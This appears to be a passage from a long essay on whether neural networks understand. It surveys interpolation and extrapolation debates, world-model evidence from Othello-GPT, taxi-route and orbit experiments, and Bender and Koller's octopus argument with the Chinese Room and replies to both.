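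*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves a more general result about rules that depend on whether two things are identical. If a transformation of the inputs makes no difference to the training data or the learning method, the trained network will give the same output for an input before and after the transformation. With some common input encodings, ordinary deep networks meet this condition and so cannot learn such rules.

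Marcus accepts part of this. In a footnote to *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he grants that success depends heavily on how one sets up and represents the problem, and he offers the identity function only as a simple illustration of a wider weakness. In the experiment, one kind of network did not extend a rule to a digit that had never varied in training. This can't show that networks in general only interpolate, partly because Marcus gave the "training space" no exact boundary, describing it as a cloud of points around the examples.

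### Inside and outside the convex hull

One way to draw an exact boundary is to use the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all points of a dataset. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

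x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define a model as interpolating when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data or on its edge, and as extrapolating otherwise.

When the input is a single number, this definition fits the ordinary idea well. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) describes small networks that learned the identity function from numbers between −5 and 5. Their error grew severely on both sides of that interval when the researchers tested them on numbers from −20 to 20.

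Almost no new picture lies inside the convex hull of the training pictures. A picture is outside the hull if even one pixel is brighter than the same pixel in every training picture. A picture with thousands of pixels therefore has thousands of chances to fall outside, and far more if one also counts combinations of pixels.

Balestriero and colleagues support this with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if the dataset has more than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost surely outside if it has fewer. That threshold is about 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. These figures can only be rough, because the theorem holds in the limit as d grows.

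They also concern the wrong event. The 1988 result behind the formula is about whether *any* of the points lies inside the hull of the others, which takes far fewer points than it takes for the hull to contain a typical new point. Similarly, in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but a newcomer has an even chance of sharing one with somebody only if the group has about 253. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives the threshold for a new point. For the hull to fill a share e^(−x) of the ball, the dataset needs about (d/2x)^(d/2) points. Filling half the ball (x ≈ 0.69) takes very roughly 400 billion points in 20 dimensions and 10^93 in 100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The mistake therefore makes the case of Balestriero and colleagues look weaker than it is.

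Real pictures don't fill a ball evenly, so counting them is more informative. Balestriero and colleagues used ImageNet and ResNet-18, a network that represents each picture internally as 512 numbers, called its embedding. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and, using only those, counted how many test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. They did the same with an untrained copy of the network, whose parameters were still random.

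| Numbers compared | Test pictures inside the hull, untrained network (%) | Test pictures inside the hull, trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 90 |
| 20 | 30 | 26 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |

A picture outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside it on all 512, so at most about 1 per cent of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the full embedding. The figures are almost the same for the untrained network, which can't recognise anything, so being inside the hull seems to have little to do with whether a network can tell what a picture shows. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and that the distinction, defined this way, does not indicate how well a network generalises.

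The definition also gives a strange result for Marcus's experiment. Each five-digit binary number is a corner of a five-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of the other corners. The new even numbers 6 and 14 were therefore outside the hull of the training data, as was 15. By this definition, the networks extrapolated correctly to 6 and 14, although Marcus used those numbers as examples of interpolation.

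A picture can also be outside the hull without being far from it. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test picture in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lay outside. But the farthest CIFAR-10 picture was about 3,500 units from the hull, less than the average distance between two training pictures (4,838 units), and random points would have been much farther out. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training data, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as asking a network trained on shoes to find tumours in liver scans. Sceptics worry mostly about cases like the tumours, and we learn little about those by counting how many ordinary test pictures lie outside the hull.

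### Interpolating along a curve

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, has a different idea of interpolation. If you photograph a cup as it rotates on a turntable, each picture consists of thousands of numbers, but only the angle varies, so the pictures lie along a single closed curve in the space of all possible pictures. The picture at 45 degrees lies between those at 40 and 50 degrees on that curve, but it isn't a weighted average of them, which would be a blurred double exposure. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a curved surface with more dimensions, a manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, many kinds of natural data lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than each example has numbers.

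In the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that "deep nets generalize via interpolation on a manifold". A network can handle new camera angles or lighting if its training data cover such variation extensively, but it can't handle kinds of variation missing from the data. Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation of people, who can adapt to new situations with little or no new data. In his example, a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few launches.

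Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They simulated data that lay along a single curve in spaces of more and more dimensions, and the number of points needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. Chollet can accept this result because a new point still lies between its neighbours along the curve, which is what he means by interpolation.

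Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to find the manifold inside small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each network represented a picture as 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress these into a few numbers and reconstruct all 128. With four to eight numbers, the classifier remained about as accurate when it used the reconstruction. Most test pictures lay inside the hull in this compressed space, though not in the original layer.

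This is good evidence that these networks reduce a picture to a handful of varying features. The share of pictures inside the hull is less impressive, because most new points fall inside when there are few dimensions and tens of thousands of training pictures. Balestriero and colleagues had found about 90 per cent of pictures inside the hull with ten dimensions, even for the untrained network. When Bonnasse-Gahot allowed 16 dimensions, the share fell to about half.

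Yousefzadeh had earlier reported "no trace" of such a manifold, after finding every CIFAR-10 test picture outside the hull in a layer of only 64 numbers. The two findings are compatible because a curved surface with a few dimensions can bend through all 64 dimensions of the layer, as the pictures of the cup do, and new points on it will then lie outside the hull.

### More meanings of the same words

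Researchers also say that a network is in the "interpolation regime" when it makes no errors on its training data, so that its function passes through every training point. Some image classifiers did this even when trained on random labels. The term doesn't describe where new inputs lie, so a network can be in the interpolation regime and still extrapolate. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing these two senses of interpolation.

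Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define extrapolation in a footnote as going outside the convex hull. Each point is a whole collection of data, not a single input. In one of their examples, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label better than its shape does in every training collection, but the link between colour and label is reversed in the test collection. A network that relies on colour will then fail even if no single picture looks unfamiliar.

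*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* adds the term "hyperpolation" for predictions about points outside the subspace or manifold that the data occupy. Predictions about Marcus's odd numbers would qualify because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the odd numbers differ from the even numbers in a direction at right angles to all the training data.

### Distance from the training data

Much of this dispute disappears if the parties stop using the words "interpolate" and "extrapolate". Balestriero and colleagues hold that new pictures almost always lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Chollet holds that networks do well on variation their training data cover and badly on variation the data leave out. These claims are compatible, and Freeborn thinks both are probably true. Ruis (2021), in a blog post also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*,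 reproduces the simulations and concludes that people should not use the two terms, as defined by the hull, when they talk about generalisation.

There is still a factual question about how quickly performance falls as new cases get further from the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot provides direct evidence for small image classifiers. In the 16-dimensional space, a test image's distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether the test image was inside the hull. The networks tended to be right about images just outside the hull but close to a training image, and made more mistakes on images inside the hull but far from any training image.

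Whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating depends on how one measures distance. Pixels are a poor choice because moving a cat across a picture changes many pixels, but the picture still obviously shows a cat. Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance inside the trained network. But a network that has learned well places new pictures close to old ones of the same kind, so a short distance there may partly reflect the success it is supposed to predict. In Marcus's experiment, 15 either lies between 14 and 16 or has a digit unlike any in the training data, depending on how one writes the numbers.

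This freedom can make it impossible to refute the claim that networks only interpolate. In a reply to Marcus that Mitchell and colleagues report, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wrote that no method extrapolates, and that what looks like extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. Mitchell and colleagues answer with the example of Edmond Halley, who used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict the return of a comet, although its orbit of about 75 years was twice as long as any Newton had known. One could call this interpolation too, since comets and planets are alike when described in terms of gravity. But then saying that networks only interpolate is no longer a criticism, because the same is true of Halley.

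LLMs make the difficulty worse, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a question is from everything a model has read. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus says that current systems work well near their training data and break down if a problem is "far enough away". Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* calls an LLM "helpless" when it meets something with no direct equivalent in its training data. Taken literally, that is no longer true, since Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Claude had no existing proof to learn from. A defender of Chollet could reply that the proof combines methods Claude had seen. Perhaps it does, but the defender would need to say in advance which problems are too far away. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems are probably poor at extrapolating beyond the manifold of their data. Testing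 that claim also requires a way to locate the manifold before anyone knows where a system fails.

Researchers who control the training data can set the boundary between interpolation and extrapolation in advance, as Marcus did by leaving out the odd numbers. The network that added on a clock with 113 hours gave correct answers for pairs it had never seen, but each number in those pairs had almost certainly appeared in other pairs during training. If the researchers had left out one number altogether, the network would probably have failed on it, because it would have had no examples from which to learn that number's position on the clock.

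Even a clear failure far from the training data would not settle whether a system understands its target. For a one-minute fall, EQUATION's formula gives 17,640 metres, but a skydiver falls only about 3,000 metres in that time because of air resistance. On a model-based account, EQUATION may still understand how objects fall in a vacuum, since its formula is correct there for falls of any length.

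## Whether a network holds a model of the world

Anyone can read the formula in EQUATION, but a neural network contains only parameters and the numbers computed from them. Someone who holds a model-based account of understanding therefore has to work out whether those numbers include a representation of the target. Researchers usually ask whether the network has a "world model", and many, including Keyon Vafa, treat the answer as an answer about understanding too. Chen and colleagues observe that computer scientists use tests of world models both to attribute understanding and to deny it.

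The new question is easier to test, but people also mean different things by "world model".

### What counts as a world model

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, take the term from cognitive science and define world models as "causal abstractions of the entities and processes in the real world" that preserve the structure of those things. A street map preserves structure because it joins two junctions only if a street joins them in the city. Chen and colleagues quote another wording, in which the representations must also be "behaviorally efficacious", meaning that they affect what the system does, so a map that a system contains but never uses would not qualify.

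Yildirim and Paul contrast knowledge that draws on a world model with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks well. In 2023 they asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. The change of words should not have affected a system that worked out the answer from a model of how objects balance. The example illustrates the distinction, but GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result doesn't show how current LLMs would answer.

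Other researchers use "world model" more loosely. In *World Models* (2018), it means a network that learns to predict what happens in a simulated environment, so that a smaller network can use it when learning to act there. Chen and colleagues note that looser uses often just highlight a model's impressive predictions. In that sense, even LOOK-UP might have a modest world model of falling objects. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term has no precise definition.

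Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) try to supply one in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They imagine a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using pictures from a camera. The network computes a function f from pictures to motor commands. Roughly, it uses a world model if one can split that function into two steps:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here h maps the picture x to the state of the world, and g maps that state to a command. They add conditions to ensure that the state is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task. If the input already listed the robot's position, for instance, finding that position inside the network would not show what the network had learned. Their definition covers only the state of the world, and they leave a system's model of the effects of its actions for later work.

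### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, the network that persuaded Andrew Ng, in *Emergent World Representations*. They wanted to know whether a network trained to predict sequences only memorises "surface statistics" or also represents the process that produces the sequences.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

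Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. The network received no board or rules, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to B4. Its task was to continue a game with any legal move, good or bad. On new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy.

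To check that the network had not memorised games, they trained another copy on games that never opened with C5. There are four opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. On games that did open with C5, the copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time. Some of the same positions may have come up in its training games, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but it had never received any board as input.

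Li and colleagues then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty, and the best were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so most of what it could read came from the network's training.

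A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The wear on a car's tyres carries information about how far the car has travelled, but the car doesn't use it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that any model that predicts well will have some internal variables that correlate with the process behind its data. Following other philosophers, they require that a representation play a causal role in the model's behaviour and that the model use it to succeed.

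Li and colleagues therefore intervened on the network. If a probe found a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe found a black disc there, then let the calculation continue. If the network used this representation to choose moves, its predictions should then have been legal on the altered board. Counting both legal moves left out and illegal moves included, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 mistakes instead of 2.59. The network cannot have learned what to do on those boards by storing examples of them.

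### Mine and theirs

The probes that worked in this study were small neural networks with a hidden layer, so they may have calculated some of the answer themselves. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's numbers, can calculate much less on their own, but they got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong in Li and colleagues' tests.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of by colour. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a network can apply one method on every turn if it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "black" failed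 because the pattern that stood for black on one turn stood for white on the next.

This also made interventions simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity at each layer. The altered network made 0.10 mistakes per position. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear information about the board even in single-layer Othello networks. Researchers still use the original network as a test case, most recently in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which examines how to detect rule violations in it.

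The represented board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game onwards, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in a layer before the first one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several methods at once.

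On a model-based account, Othello-GPT understands only where the discs are and which moves are legal, since nothing in its training required it to know which moves are good. Yildirim and Paul accept the result as evidence that predicting tokens can produce a world model, but they have reservations about extending it to LLMs. Othello is a small world that 20 million games cover densely, and each of its squares can have its own token. Most of what people write about has no such list of parts. A full world model may also take more computation than a cruder method that predicts the next token nearly as well.

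### A taxi network and its impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

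Their main experiment used routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. They trained a separate transformer on each of three kinds of route: shortest routes, shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. All three networks nearly always predicted a legal turn. Probes identified the current intersection correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

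The researchers then tested whether each network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network that has a map and keeps track of its position should accept the same ones. They call this measure compression, and a perfect score is 1. They also replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns, like detours, and checked whether the whole route remained valid.

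| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours (%) | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced (%) | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by the routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional random errors could not easily explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

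They applied the same tests to Othello. The network trained on random games did well at recognising identical boards and telling different boards apart. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games did badly, and its games went wrong as soon as the researchers introduced detours. The taxi results therefore don't overturn the findings about Othello-GPT. Among the taxi networks, too, the one trained on random routes did better than those trained on efficient ones. Random data may help because it covers many situations that skilled players and efficient drivers avoid.

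### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task. It compares this ability with the step from Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of planetary orbits, to Isaac Newton, who explained them with a law that also applies to other problems.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where each planet would be next and did so almost perfectly for new systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

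F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

A larger test used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program was run on the network's predicted forces for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, so the task was possible for a system with the right variables.

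A similar test on Othello gave less clear results. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that led to the same position, and often different labels to games that led to different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The researchers conclude that networks already trained on Othello don't use the board on new tasks, and find that these networks tend to treat two boards alike if the same moves are legal on both.

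However, the Othello training did help with tasks more closely related to the game. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. It had evidently learned something reusable about the discs, even if the tests with random labels did not show it.

The study also ran a small test on three LLMs from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining values without being told they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. At most, this shows that the models failed to recognise an unlabelled physical quantity from ten examples, not that they can't apply Newton's law when asked. Newer models might do better.

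### What two groups found in 2026

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi network trained on random routes and found a fairly good map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. To find out whether the network used this information, they changed the represented position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, the network's next move then led to the destination in at least one trial.

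They also tested whether the network represented streets. They inserted the representation of an intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which other intersections became more active. The correct one ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network also had a kind of compass for the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

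The routes implied an impossible map largely because the network represents more than 4,500 intersections using far fewer independent directions in its internal activity, so the representations overlap and can interfere with each other. The signal for the true position is normally strong enough to prevent errors, but it weakens when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The representation of a wrong intersection can then become active, and the network picks a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

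This also casts doubt on what the compression score measures. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes in which both routes ended at the same intersection. The network represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the same routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures therefore came from long, unusual journeys, even though the network recognised that both routes had led to the same place.

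The reply is convincing for the network trained on random routes, but that network performed best of the three. The networks trained on shortest routes went wrong after far fewer detours, and this analysis does not show that they also had good maps.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to the format of the data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones. The network never fully learned how the intervals were arranged in space, so it lacked accurate distances and could hardly discover a law that depends on them.

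Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. When it saw 100, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less well. They call this a Keplerian world model. When it saw only two, the probes could recover the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well, which they call a Newtonian world model. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions.

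This shows that a transformer can learn variables that matter in Newton's theory, but it doesn't show that the network in the 2025 study had learned them. The new task was also easier. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force per unit of the planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. And the evidence comes from probes, which leaves open whether the transformer used the force to make its predictions.

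### How accurate, general and unified it must be

Part of the disagreement about the taxi network is verbal. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the network can produce all the legal routes and no others, whereas Beckmann and colleagues look for a map inside the network and ask whether it is used. A network may contain a good map but sometimes track its position on it incorrectly, just as a person who knows a city well may take wrong turns when tired. Such a network can fail the first standard and pass the second.

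The disagreement was also factual. Vafa told Harvard that the network was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn" and had no real conception of Manhattan. He had inferred this claim about the network's inner workings from its routes, and the newer evidence counts against it. The practical warning in the 2024 study remains correct, because a network with a good map can still direct a driver to make an illegal turn.

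Nobody has established how accurate a network's map must be to count as a model of the world. A result of 76.6 per cent for streets may seem high for a network that saw only lists of turns, but low for a navigation system. The required accuracy depends on what the map is for, so more measurements can't determine it.

The studies also test for different amounts of generality. Othello-GPT had to use its internal board only to predict legal moves, while the orbit network had to use its knowledge for a task it had never met. Kepler would have failed the orbit test because he did not have Newton's concept of gravitational force. Arguably, he understood the paths of the planets but not the forces behind them. Liu and colleagues compare their Keplerian network's curve-fitting to memorising the training distribution, and they reserve scientific understanding for systems that discover the underlying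 mechanism. But an ellipse is a real regularity that holds for orbits the network has never seen, so the network has a good model of the shape of orbits, though not of gravity.

Chen and colleagues ask whether a world model may be isolated or must connect with more general knowledge. Another question is how unified it must be. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network relied on a "bag of heuristics", like the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. This is compatible with the interventions on the board, because many separate rules could together produce a board representation that the network then uses. Whether to call such a collection one world model is partly a choice of words. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking instead how a network represents its surroundings, tracks its position and chooses what to do, since it can be good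 at one of these and bad at another.

### What looking inside can establish

These experiments were possible because the researchers knew exactly what world had produced the data, so they could compare the network with a complete board, a complete street plan or Newton's law. Researchers have no such complete description of the world behind an LLM's training text. Yildirim and Paul discuss a study of how language models represent colours, in which the similarities between colours in the model correlated with those in human perception at only about 0.2. They expected larger models to do better, but colour is a simple case compared with physics or other people's intentions.

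Researchers can find and alter particular representations in an LLM. Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern of activity in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affected what the model wrote. But a representation of one bridge is much less than a model of San Francisco, and the effect of such an extreme change is weak evidence of how the model normally uses the pattern.

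A complete account of a model's mechanisms would settle more, but Vafa and colleagues (2025) note that the mechanisms of large models are hard to understand, and that what researchers find there may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. They studied how networks learn new tasks instead.

Without a full account, showing that a network has a world model is easier than showing that it lacks one. A probe and a successful intervention can establish that a network represents a board and uses that representation. If a probe finds nothing, the network may have no such representation, or the researchers may have looked for black and white pieces when the network represents them as "mine" and "yours".

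## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller object to papers that credit models such as BERT with "understanding" or "comprehension" without defining either word. They supply a definition and argue from it that a system which learns only from text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

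### Understanding as recovering an intent

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what someone wants to achieve by using it, for instance to pass on information, to ask for something or just to be sociable. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a relation between them:

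M ⊆ E × I

The relation contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding e means retrieving i from it. "It's cold in here" might be a report about the temperature or a request to close the window, and a listener who understands it works out which one the speaker means.

Listeners work out what a speaker means by combining an expression's standing meaning, the part that stays constant wherever people use it, with what they know about the situation and the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, the listener has to infer that they should put a hand inside their coat, because the words don't mention it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces this distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice.

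Both kinds of meaning connect language to something outside it. That could be the room two people share, but also a bank account or an imaginary world.

This definition treats understanding as an ability, and Bender and Koller argue that a system can't acquire that ability from text alone. Their claim differs from an origin requirement, which would deny understanding to a system that had the ability but had acquired it in the wrong way.

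### The octopus

They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

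O manages small talk well, since a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote similar-looking messages, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that whoever wrote the words meant something by them. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't connect "bear" or "sticks" with anything and has no useful advice. Bender and Koller write that O would now fail the Turing test if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

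The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it.
2. Intents and standing meanings connect expressions to things outside language.
3. A language model learns only from form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn those connections.

It follows that a language model can't learn to understand language.

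Two stricter examples support the fourth premise. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without receiving any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, it learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but argue that they are unfair because of what the training data leave out.

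When Bender and Koller typed a plea for help with a bear into GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-3 later produced reasonable advice after some coaxing. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) explains why that advice did not end the argument. Bender wrote in an online discussion that it didn't really matter whether the octopus (O) could fool the islander (A), because the story was meant to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". She had also called it a "category error" to say that a system that has seen only form understands meaning. Koller, however, agreed that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose such a system.

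These are different claims. If attributing understanding to a model is a category error, nothing the model writes could count as evidence of it. Koller's claim is a prediction that could turn out to be false, but it has no deadline. Michael thinks this is partly why neither side could convince the other with evidence.

Bender and Koller's reason for the prediction is that people constantly form new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But the network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours also received only tokens, and it stopped relying on stored answers once it had found the structure behind them. O could do something similar if the messages contained enough structure, but the fourth premise is that they do not.

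In 2021 Bender and three colleagues gave this view its best-known slogan when they called language models "stochastic parrots". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains the phrase as describing systems that join linguistic forms according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. The slogan is much more widely known than the definition, and people can repeat it without accepting any of the four premises.

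### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is a precursor to the octopus thought experiment. Searle imagines someone who can't read Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to write answers so good that the people outside believe the writer knows the language. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

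According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally. The person would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can insist that the memorised system understands something that the person running it does not. Both sides have now specified the system, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but they agree about everything that happens in the room, so further observation won't resolve their disagreement.

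Searle grants that the answers are perfect, whereas Bender and Koller expect a system trained on form to fail a sensitive enough test. Good performance can therefore count against their argument but not against Searle's. Searle's aim is also less clear than it seems. Nonzero points out that in the 1980 paper Searle says computers lack "intentionality", the property of being about something, and doesn't mention consciousness. In 2010 he said the same argument showed that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality".

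### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the second premise. They think a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent, though nobody learned the word from such examples. They share a role: you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that someone delivers it. Similarly, most people can't say what force ultimately is, but their thoughts about it aren't meaningless, since the equation f = m × a relates it to mass and acceleration.

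If this is right, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to determine whether it has meanings, because they can't tell from its training data. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colours, and that LLMs could match such structures to the real ones after a few examples.

They also list expressions that refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine", and accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference is the key to meaning. These examples are weaker than they look because Bender and Koller define meaning by intent and explicitly allow intents about abstract or imaginary things.

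The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, and their dispute is partly about how to use the word "meaning". Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning". Both could say, without using the word "meaning", that a learner with only text can find out a lot about how "coconut" relates to "tree" and "milk" but couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

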